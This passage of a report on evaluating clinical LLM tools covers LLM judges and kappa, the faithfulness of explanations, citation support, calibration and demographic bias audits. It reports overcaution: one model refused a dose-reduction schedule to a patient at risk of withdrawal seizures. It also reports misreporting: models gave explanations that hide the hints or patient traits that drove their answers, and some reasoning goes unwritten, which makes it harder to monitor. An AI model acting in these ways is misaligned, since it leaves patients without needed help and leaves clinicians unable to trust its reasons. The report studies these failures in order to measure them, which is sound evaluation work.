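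A hospital should therefore not expect the tool to correct its advice if clinicians can only click "reject". Clinicians can still ignore the tool and act correctly, so an unresolved error may not reach the patient. If clinicians can type corrections, evaluators should keep grading the tool's advice for several decisions after each correction.

### Checking an LLM judge with Cohen's kappa

Running 24 systems on NOHARM's 1,100 tasks produces 26,400 answers, far more than clinicians could grade by hand. An LLM judge can grade them all, but first the evaluators have to check it on a sample that clinicians have also graded. The percentage of matching grades can be misleading when most answers are safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

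kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two hypothetical judges from earlier each agree with clinicians on 95 of 100 notes. One judge misses all five unsafe notes because it calls every note safe, so its chance agreement is also 95% and its kappa is 0. The other catches all five but also raises five false alarms, so it calls ten notes unsafe where the clinicians call five. Its chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86, and its kappa is (0.95 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or about 0.64.

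For grades with several levels, evaluators often use weighted kappa, which treats a one-level disagreement as less serious than a three-level one. They should also measure how well clinicians agree with one another, because they can hardly expect a judge to match a standard that clinicians do not share.

NOHARM's judge agreed with three physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another, with a weighted kappa of 0.80 over 1,410 labels, compared with 0.78 among the physicians. But the judge only labels whether a plan contains each action on the list fully, partly or not at all. Earlier ratings by physicians determine how harmful an error is.

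ClinTraj's judge had to assess harm directly, and it agreed with the human reference ratings much less. Kappa was 0.54 for whether the final diagnosis was acceptable and only 0.21 for whether a decision was potentially unsafe. The judge rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the reference ratings. The clinicians also often disagreed with one another. When ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions in a pilot, their multi-rater kappa for moderate or severe potential harm was 0.16.

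Other research shows the same contrast between checking facts and assessing harm. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of LLM judges in healthcare. In one of them, Diekmann and colleagues compared five LLM judges with experts on answers to patients' questions. The judges matched the experts' labels 97.6% of the time on whether an answer agreed with the scientific consensus, but only 68.2% on missing content and 70.0% on the extent of possible harm.

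### Why two graders of omissions disagreed

Gringras (2026) reports a much lower kappa in *IatroBench*. *IatroBench* tests six LLMs on 60 scenarios, most of them designed so that an overcautious answer could leave someone in danger. In one, a patient has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years and has ten days' supply left. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, but the patient's psychiatrist has retired and the family doctor won't prescribe the drug. In a second version, a psychiatrist asks about the same situation. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the psychiatrist a schedule for reducing the dose, but it refused to give the patient one and suggested ways to find a prescriber.

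Two LLMs graded the answers for harm of omission on a scale from 0 to 4. Gemini 3 Flash used a general rubric, while Claude Opus 4.6 used a physician's checklist of critical actions for each scenario. The kappa between them was 0.014. An earlier version of the paper reported 0.045, but that figure came from mistakenly comparing grades for different answers. Of the 551 answers in which Claude found some harm of omission, Gemini scored 477 as zero.

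This figure measures agreement between two LLMs, so it is not directly comparable with NOHARM's 0.80. Gringras also had two physicians grade 100 answers with Gemini's rubric, and those results are a fairer comparison.

| Graders compared | What they decided | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| NOHARM: judge and physicians | Whether the plan contains a listed action | 0.80 |
| ClinTraj: judge and human reference | Whether a decision is potentially unsafe | 0.21 |
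| IatroBench: Gemini and each of two physicians | Harm of omission, same rubric | 0.57 and 0.75 |
| IatroBench: the two physicians | Harm of omission, same rubric | 0.58 |
| IatroBench: Gemini and the checklist grader | Harm of omission, different instructions | 0.014 |

The general rubric is probably the main cause of the disagreement. An answer that offers "at least one concrete, actionable path forward" cannot score above 1. Sending the alprazolam patient to an emergency department meets that condition, so Gemini scored the refusal as harmless, and so did both physicians when they applied the same rubric to a refusal from a later run. A judge can therefore agree closely with physicians and still miss omissions if the rubric they share doesn't penalize those omissions.

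Omission scores also depended on which LLM applied the general rubric, with Google's models giving the lowest and Anthropic's the highest. When NOHARM used a different company's model as the reviewer in its grading process, agreement with physicians barely changed. Matching a plan against a list leaves less room for differences in judgement than deciding how serious an omission is. IatroBench's scores also cluster at 0 and 1, which lowers kappa even when graders are rarely far apart.

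None of this shows that the checklist grader was right. Gringras had planned to check it against physicians but did not, and only seven of the answers physicians graded also have a checklist score. On those seven, the checklist grader's average was 1.43, while the physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. The alprazolam case is also disputable, because ten days is too short for a safe withdrawal from that dose, and a doctor could reasonably argue that the patient needs a prescriber more than a withdrawal schedule.

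Evaluators can avoid much of this trouble by having physicians list the necessary actions and rate the severity of each omission in advance, as in NOHARM, and using the judge only to match answers to the list. Clinicians should also reread some of the answers the judge passed, since any omissions it missed will be among them. But spot checks are not enough when the pass mark is zero severe errors. Suppose the judge passes 280 of the clinics' 300 answers and clinicians reread a random 60 of those. If 12 of the 280 contained a severe error, the clinicians would have about a one in 20 chance of finding none of them. With only 300 answers to grade, clinicians should read them all.

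## Checking the reasons, sources and confidence the system gives

A clinical LLM tool usually gives reasons for its recommendation, often cites sources, and sometimes states how confident it is. Doctors use this information to decide which answers need a closer look. If it is misleading, they will check the wrong answers, even when the tool's advice is usually good. Evaluators should therefore test the reasons, sources and confidence separately from the advice.

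### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can seem plausible to a clinician without being faithful to what drove the model's answer. Suppose a tool recommends the antibiotic nitrofurantoin for a woman with a bladder infection and explains that some alternatives would interact with her warfarin. The pharmacology is correct, but if the tool would have recommended nitrofurantoin even if she were not taking warfarin, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. It does this patient no harm, but her doctor may conclude that the tool checks for interactions and stop checking for them with later patients.

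*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two faults in explanations. An unsound explanation cites something that did not affect the answer, like the warfarin, while an incomplete one leaves out something that did. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of incompleteness. When asked 100 times which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, GPT-3.5 chose the woman 74% of the time. When the candidates' genders were swapped and nothing else changed, it chose the woman, now the other candidate, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender, so reading a single explanation could not have revealed gender's influence.

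### Written reasons and SHAP values

Older decision-support tools, such as risk scores, have no written reasons to check. Their developers often use a feature-attribution method, which calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction. The best-known method is SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a score puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 10% with neither fever nor a high white-cell count, 20% with either one, and 24% with both. Fever adds 10 percentage points if it enters the calculation first and 4 if it enters second. SHAP averages over the possible orders and gives fever 7 points. The white-cell count also gets 7, and together they account for the 14 points between 10% and 24%.

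SHAP can show which inputs moved a prediction and by how much, but not why they matter to the model, as Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*. For example, if SHAP assigns seven points to fever, that could reflect the biology of infection, or the fact that nurses take temperatures more often on wards with sicker patients. Yang and Liu (2026) warn in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* that SHAP values can also shift substantially when developers resample the data, especially for rare outcomes, and that the method divides credit arbitrarily among inputs that tend to occur together. They recommend reporting a confidence interval for each value and grouping closely related inputs.

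SHAP is a poor fit for an LLM that writes a treatment plan. An evaluator can use it to measure how each word of a prompt affects the probability of one answer, but this produces only a weight for each word. An LLM's written reasons are easier to use because a doctor can check the argument against medical knowledge, but they may not describe how the model reached its answer. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A written explanation can therefore omit the decisive step even if everything in it is true.

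### Three measures and a worked case

Evaluators can test a model's written reasons by changing the question and checking whether the answer changes. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) did this in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* with six LLMs and 150 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models included GPT-4o-mini and two medical models, MedGemma and OpenBioLLM, but none of the strongest models of late 2026. Each model had to give its reasoning, three to five key clinical concepts, an answer and a confidence score.

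The explanation stability index (ESI) measures whether a model gives similar reasoning each time. The team asked each question ten times and converted each piece of reasoning into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. ESI is the average similarity over all pairs of runs:

ESI = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × the sum of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of runs

Here n is the number of runs, and cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) is the similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 for identical texts. With three runs and pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, ESI would be 0.8.

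The causal faithfulness score (CFS) measures whether the cited concepts matter to the answer. The team deleted one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again:

CFS = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer / all cited concepts

The perturbation stability score (PSS) measures whether the answer survives rewording. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question three times without changing the clinical details:

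PSS = paraphrases that get the original answer / all paraphrases

One question describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, whose mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The task is to choose the most likely finding. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone. Its stated reason was that the baby had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition that can cause all of these problems.

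| Cited concept removed | Answer |
|---|---|
| Facial features | Unchanged |
| Heart defect | Changed |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Changed |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the CFS is 0.60. One of the three paraphrases changed the answer to a different genetic disorder, so the PSS is 0.67.

The case also shows a problem with the method. DiGeorge syndrome is the model's own conclusion and is not among the baby's findings as Bolla and colleagues print them. Low parathyroid hormone appears only as an answer option, and deleting that option would force the answer to change. It is unclear what the team deleted to test either one. Only the heart defect is clearly a fact about the patient that the model cited and its answer depended on.

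Bolla and colleagues report that removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time across all models and questions. MiniMax-M2.5 had the lowest CFS, 0.13, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, 0.33. The three measures often disagreed. For example, MiniMax-M2.5's explanations were among the most stable, with an ESI of 0.88, while DeepSeek-R1's were the least stable, at 0.66.

Surprisingly, correct answers had a lower CFS than incorrect ones (0.212 against 0.398). Bolla and colleagues infer that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language. They also found that the more consistently a model answered a question, the lower its CFS tended to be (correlation −0.466).

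### Why a low score can come from good evidence

When several findings each point to the same answer, a low CFS does not show that the model made up its explanation. For example, a model might diagnose a kidney infection whenever a patient has at least two of four typical findings. If a question includes all four and the model cites them all, its explanation is accurate. But removing any one finding leaves three, so the answer never changes and the CFS is 0. If a harder question includes only two of the findings, the model uses the same rule, but removing either finding changes the answer and the CFS is 1.

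Easy exam questions tend to have many clues, and they are also the ones that models get right. Redundant clues could therefore produce the gap between correct and incorrect answers even if the models take no shortcuts. The results by difficulty fit this explanation. MiniMax-M2.5 had a CFS of 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, although there were only 23 hard questions. Shortcuts would produce the same pattern, so these data cannot separate the two explanations. Bolla and colleagues list redundant clues among their limitations.

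Random variation is another possible cause. On average, the six models gave their usual answer in 73% to 96% of runs. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, two identical queries will get different answers 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If the split is 60% to 40%, they will differ 48% of the time. A deletion that had no effect could therefore score 0.18 on a question the model answers consistently and 0.48 on one it answers less consistently.

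Bolla and colleagues do not describe repeating the unchanged question as a control, or state how much randomness they allowed in the removal test. MedGemma's CFS was 0.90 where its answers were least consistent. That score is hard to read as a sign of excellent explanations when the model could barely repeat its own answer. Evaluators could easily correct for this by asking the original question as many times as the edited one and counting only the changes beyond those that occur without the edit.

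Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on stronger models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 exam questions. The models had to quote part of the question in each reasoning step, and the team blanked out one quoted passage at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. The team calls this a lower bound on the influence of the stated reasons, because removing one step at a time does not measure the combined effect of several steps.

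They also found that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right ones wrong, and they treat this as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. But ChatGPT-5 originally got only about eight of the 100 questions wrong. Its answers to those questions probably varied between attempts, so asking again without removing anything might have corrected some of them.

### Tests that cope better with redundant evidence

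Adding a hint avoids the redundancy problem. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models then chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude did so in about half of cases. The explanations that omitted the hint were clearly incomplete, because adding it had changed the answers. A clinic could run the same test with a more realistic hint, such as a referral letter that suggests the wrong diagnosis.

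Evaluators can also remove several findings together. In an invented example, a tool diagnoses a kidney infection and cites the patient's fever and flank pain.

| Removed from the case | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Nothing, asked again | Kidney infection |
| Fever | Kidney infection |
| Flank pain | Kidney infection |
| Fever and flank pain | Bladder infection |
| Everything the tool did not cite | Kidney infection |

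Removing one finding at a time gives a CFS of 0, which would make the explanation look false, but removing both shows that they mattered. The last row tests whether the explanation is complete. If the diagnosis had changed, something the tool left out of its explanation would have to have influenced it.

Luo and colleagues use this kind of joint removal to change the answer. Their method deletes everything the first explanation did not credit, asks again and returns the new answer. In a test with planted hints in factual questions, the correlation between what influenced the answers and what the explanations credited rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. None of the data were medical. In a clinic, the method would be risky as a permanent part of a tool and is safer as a test. If the model overlooked an allergy the first time, the method would delete the allergy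 from the patient's information before asking again.

Matton and colleagues use more realistic edits and a finer measure. A second LLM lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question without one of them, so that it still reads naturally. The tested model answers each version 50 times. The effect of a concept is the distance between the two sets of answers (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which can register a shift from 95% to 70% for one option even if that option stays the favourite. Repeating the questions also helps to separate real effects from random variation. The final score compares these effects with the explanations:

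faithfulness = correlation between each concept's effect and how often the explanations credit it

A score of 1 means explanations credit concepts in proportion to their effects, and 0 means no relationship. On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These estimates are rough because there were so few questions, and the 90% interval for Claude runs from 0.01 to 0.59.

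One question concerns the long-term care of a 19-year-old with anorexia who collapsed at cheerleading practice. The detail with the largest effect on Claude's answers was that she was "alert and oriented". Without it, Claude's most common choice changed from cognitive behavioural therapy to inpatient psychiatric care. Its explanations never mentioned this detail, but they always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect.

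Realistic wording does not solve the redundancy problem. In the same question, removing the word "anorexic" had almost no effect, probably because the patient also refused meals and insisted that she was fat. Matton and colleagues removed only one concept at a time in the medical test and left joint changes to future work. They suggest that replacing a fact causes less trouble than removing it, since a model is less likely to infer the old value when the text gives a new one. They avoided replacements in the medical test because it can be unclear what a small change in a measurement means. Replacement should work well for clear-cut facts, such as whether a patient takes warfarin.

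All these experiments used multiple-choice questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues for extending them to free-text lists of diagnoses. It also argues for testing faithfulness in a separate experiment, because graders cannot judge it from the answer alone. The clinics could decide in advance what counts as a changed answer, such as a different antibiotic or a decision not to order a culture. Even a faithful explanation may not improve a doctor's decisions, and finding out whether it does requires a separate test with clinicians.

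### Checking citations in two steps

An evaluator should first check that the cited source exists by looking up its title or identifier and opening it. They should then read the relevant passage and judge whether it supports the system's claim. A real guideline on urinary infections does not support "treat for three days" if it recommends five. A passage may also support only part of a claim, such as the choice of drug but not the dose.

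Recently, systems have failed mostly by citing sources that do not support their claims. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with relevant sections from four guidelines. The models had to attach a word-for-word quote to every clinical claim. Software checked that each quote appeared in the guideline, and an LLM judge decided whether the quotes supported every detail of the claim.

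| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims the quotes fully support | Claims fully supported after a wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always quoted accurately, but usually left out part of the evidence. In one answer it advised low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. Its quote supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but did not mention 12 weeks. For the last column, the judge looked for such missing details in the rest of the text the model had read, and often found them. The judge did this only for partly supported claims, so for models that often fail to quote, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, the column understates how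 much of their output the guidelines support.

The LLM judge agreed well with two human annotators on a sample of 70 claims, with kappas of 0.86 and 0.81, though both annotators were on the research team. The conditions favoured the models, because GPT-4o-mini generated the questions from the same guidelines that the models then received. Results may be worse when a tool has to search the open web. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 audit in which 50–90% of responses from seven LLMs were not fully supported by their sources. In that audit, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported even for GPT-4o with web search.

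Citations, like written reasons, can be unfaithful. The same review describes a study by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a retrieval system and found that whether it attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A tool can write a sentence from what it learned in training and then attach a source that happens to agree. That may be good enough for a doctor checking a dose, but a correct citation doesn't prove that the tool based its advice on the source.

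These rates are a problem for the six clinics, whose plan requires all 200 sampled citations to exist and support the advice. A tool that fully supports 93% of its claims has less than a one in a million chance of passing. The clinics could keep this requirement for details that could injure someone if wrong, such as doses, durations and interactions, and set a lower one for the rest. They should still check citations, because *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that physicians who judged that a citation supported an answer were more likely to defer to the answer, even when it was wrong.

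Automatic checkers can reduce the work of checking sources but cannot replace a human reader. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge whether an article supports a claim. Across five sets of biomedical claims, it matched the reference labels about 73% of the time, about as often as GPT-5, although some of the mismatches came from faulty labels. The team also ran it on published clinical guidelines, and a manual check of 100 citations it flagged confirmed that a significant proportion did not support the text. Human authors also cite sources that don't support their claims, so the clinics' current reference tools are worth checking in the same way.

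### Calibration

If a tool is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. For example, if it chooses an antibiotic in ten cases, each with 80% confidence that the choice fits the local guideline, about eight of the choices should fit.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points |
| 70% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 3 points |
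| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 points |

The tool's average confidence is 76%, but only 60% of its answers are right. Expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each row by its number of cases. Here it is 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 0, or about 16 points. Ten cases are far too few for a real evaluation, because even a tool with a true accuracy of 90% would have about an 8% chance of getting three or fewer out of five cases right.

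Good calibration is not enough to make confidence useful. A tool that is right in 60% of cases and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help a doctor decide which answers to check. Evaluators should also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. In the ten cases it is 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

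Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answer recurs. Bolla and colleagues found that the model with the most consistent answers, MedGemma, was also the most accurate, and the least consistent, OpenBioLLM, was the least accurate. They also found that consistent answers have low CFS, but CFS concerns the explanation, so this is not a reason to avoid the method.

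### Declining to answer

Confidence can also determine when a tool should decline to answer. The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose the clinics score a right answer as +1, a wrong answer as −4 and a refusal as 0. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.8.

The tool in the table would answer the five cases where its confidence is 90% and decline the other five. It would get three right and two wrong, scoring −5 in total, so declining all ten would have been better. The threshold fails because the tool is badly overconfident in the cases it answers.

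Leading models differ widely in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this as a share of the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

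These figures cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a model with a higher figure can still make fewer errors overall. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest makes about six errors. One that answers only 40 correctly and gives wrong answers to 11% of the rest makes about seven, and declines the other 53. The questions also test factual knowledge, whereas a clinical tool more often lacks information about the patient. The clinics could test how the tool handles missing information by writing pairs of vignettes, one with a fact essential to the choice of antibiotic, such as the patient's kidney function, and one without it. The tool should answer the complete version, and either ask for the missing fact or decline to answer the incomplete one.

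## Testing for unequal treatment of patient groups

Two patients with the same illness can get different advice from the same tool because one is homeless, writes in a worried tone or has a name that the model associates with a particular race. Evaluators can look for this with a counterfactual audit, in which they change one patient attribute in a written case, keep the clinical facts the same and compare the answers. They can also compare how well the tool performs for different groups of real patients. A hospital needs both tests, because a tool can pass the audit and still perform poorly for patients whose records are incomplete.

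### How to run a counterfactual audit

Evaluators should start with cases in which the decision could reasonably go either way, since a demographic label is unlikely to change the advice for someone in septic shock. The cases also must not contain the answer the model is asked for. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked models to rate the pain of patients in six invented cases. The pilot cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. A copied rating cannot vary by race, so Young and Matthews removed the patient's rating before the main audit.

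Next, the evaluators write versions of each case that differ in one attribute. They can state the attribute ("a 38-year-old Black woman") or imply it with a name. Developers train models to be careful about race and sex, so a bias may appear with a name but not with an explicit label. But the result can depend on which name the evaluators choose. In the pain audit, the model Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. The average gap was 0.13 points when the white man was called Greg Baker and 0.01 when he was called Todd Walsh. If the audit had used only Greg Baker, the effect of one name would have looked like a difference between groups.

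Evaluators must repeat each question to measure random variation, as in the tests of explanations. Young and Matthews (2026) show why in *EQUITRIAGE*. They built 9,346 pairs of emergency cases from US hospital records, changing only the patient's sex and first name within each pair. Five models rated each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The rating differed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs.

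They repeated identical questions with only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, which changed its rating 0.4% of the time. Another test gives a rough check on the other four models. In it, they removed the name, age and sex from both versions, which should have left two nearly identical texts.

| Model | Rating differed, sex and name swapped | Rating differed, name, age and sex removed | Times the woman got the less urgent rating for each time the man did (swapped pairs) |
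|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

For the last three models, the rating changed about as often, or more often, when the model was not given the patient's sex. Most of their changes were therefore probably random, although removing the age may have made the ratings less stable. DeepSeek may still treat women and men unequally, because random changes should affect both equally, but it gave the woman the less urgent rating in about 8% of all pairs and the man in about 4%. Evaluators should therefore count the changes in each direction as well as the total.

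Evaluators should compare recommended tests, urgency and treatment separately. A tool might recommend sending homeless patients to hospital sooner but suggest fewer scans once they arrive, and a combined score could hide both differences.

Finally, clinicians decide which differences are medically warranted. In the six clinics' tool for urinary infections, changing the patient's sex from female to male should change the plan, because men usually need a urine culture and a longer course of antibiotics. A homeless patient may do better on a single-dose antibiotic, but homelessness is no reason to skip the culture. The clinicians should write these rules down before they see the tool's answers, because a fluent explanation can make almost any difference look reasonable.

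An LLM judge is not a safe substitute for human reviewers. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to grade eleven models and had people check a tenth of the answers. These reviewers found that GPT-5 had missed some cases in which a model's recommendation changed with the patient's demographics for no clinical reason.

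### Labels for race, income, housing and sexuality

Omar and colleagues published the best-known audit of patient labels in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic, in 32 versions with different social and demographic labels. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the team compared these answers with a baseline from physicians and with each model's answer to the same case without a label.

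*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ labels, recommendations for a mental health assessment rose six- to sevenfold. Patients labelled as having a high income got more recommendations for advanced imaging than those with low or middle incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, which remained after the team corrected for the number of comparisons.

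Several of these groups were offered more care, which isn't necessarily an advantage. An unnecessary invasive procedure carries risk without benefit, and a doctor focused on a patient's mental health may overlook a physical cause of their symptoms.

A later audit found a similar problem in cases of dizziness, which can be a sign of anxiety or a stroke. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, wrote 100 emergency cases and tested each one without a label and with each of 33 labels. Twelve models assessed every version ten times. The largest shifts were again in referrals for mental health care.

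Bias also varies between models and tasks. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* evaluated three Chinese models. One of them, Qwen, recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women as needing less pain medication. Differences by education were less common than differences by sex, ethnicity, income or insurance.

### Tone, typos and extra spaces

Patients also differ in how they write. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this affects a model's advice. The study used 61 synthetic messages from cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, with nine altered versions of each. An LLM made some versions sound uncertain or more dramatic ("colorful"), and simple software added typos or extra spaces to others. These edits represented how patients with health anxiety, little experience of technology or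 limited English might write.

Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, answered every version three times. Another LLM recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. The team also reran the original messages and subtracted the changes that occurred without any edit. The table shows the remaining change in advice to manage the problem at home, in percentage points.

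| Edit | Extra changes in the advice | Extra cases wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Sex swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |

Overall accuracy did not change, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the extra patients wrongly told to stay at home. After the team added extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men. These figures are approximate because a small model, Llama 3 8B, wrote the tonal edits and read the answers. Clinicians' labels were available for only 60% to 80% of the cases.

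A follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared models with ten physicians, who made 7,356 judgements in total. No physician saw more than one version of the same case. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original cases (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points on versions written in dramatic language.

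Rewriting a message might change its medical meaning, so the team repeated the analysis using only cases in which most physicians gave the same advice for both versions. In these cases, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, but only 1.3 for MedGemma-27B. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed, partly because the team had selected cases in which the majority's advice stayed the same.

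The edits in the first study led models to recommend less care. In the second study, most models recommended more unnecessary care than physicians did, and often even more after an edit. Evaluators should therefore count recommendations for too little care as well as too much.

### How seven models wrote about cost and access

An audit can also find differences in wording when the main recommendation stays the same. In *Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.3, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3, to plan the care of a five-year-old boy with poorly controlled asthma. The boy was called either Liam Miller or DeShawn Washington, and lived in either Palo Alto, California, or Indianola, Mississippi. In March 2026, the team ran each of the four combinations 20 times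 on every model, for a total of 560 plans.

The main measure was how often a plan used terms about money, such as "insurance", "copayment" or "charity care".

| Patient | Financial terms per 1,000 words | Plans recommending a social worker, care coordinator or similar |
|---|---|---|
| Liam, Palo Alto | 2.0 | 27.9% |
| DeShawn, Palo Alto | 2.9 | 45.7% |
| Liam, Indianola | 4.7 | 70.7% |
| DeShawn, Indianola | 5.5 | 77.9% |

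In the main statistical model, the name DeShawn raised the rate of financial terms by 47% and the Indianola address raised it by 140%. The effect of the address is well supported, but the effect of the name is less certain because the 20 plans from one model for one patient resemble each other. When the team averaged each set of 20 and compared the 28 averages, the confidence interval for the name just included zero. There was also only one name for each race, so the Greg Baker problem applies here too.

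Some of the difference may be good care, because Indianola is much further from specialists than Palo Alto and a family there may need help with travel. Distance cannot justify a difference between DeShawn and Liam when both live in Palo Alto. A busy doctor who reads several sentences about charity care might assume that the family cannot afford the better treatment. Liu and colleagues did not test whether doctors make this assumption, and they don't claim that the wording harmed anyone. Every plan named a leading hospital first, whatever the boy's name or address. But 83% of the plans began discussing treatment without first offering practical help with access, even though the models often mentioned the difficulties.

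### Whether the effects persist in newer models

The effects persist unevenly, and stating a patient's race seems to matter less than it did in some older models. In their pain audit, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations during November 2026, using six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician. They compared white men with seven other combinations of race and sex. None of the 1,386 differences remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. With the 50 cases, all but one of the 238 differences in pain ratings were demonstrably smaller than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

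The results for opioids are less conclusive. In nine of 238 comparisons, the team could not rule out a difference of more than ten percentage points in how often a model offered opioids. With a less strict correction, applied within each configuration, six differences remained significant. In all six, Black patients received higher pain ratings or more opioid offers.

The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For the same white male patients, one model chose the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%. Some models also became more cautious with opioids when they reasoned for longer. A hospital should therefore audit the exact configuration it plans to use, and repeat the audit after launch whenever the supplier changes that configuration.

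Other attributes affect the advice. DeepSeek-V3.1 treated women's cases as less urgent, and the 2026 dizziness and asthma audits found differences by social label and address. Young and Matthews describe a triage audit in which psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. Neither this audit nor the same team's pain audit included a flagship model from the leading US laboratories, so a hospital that uses such a model cannot rely on these results.

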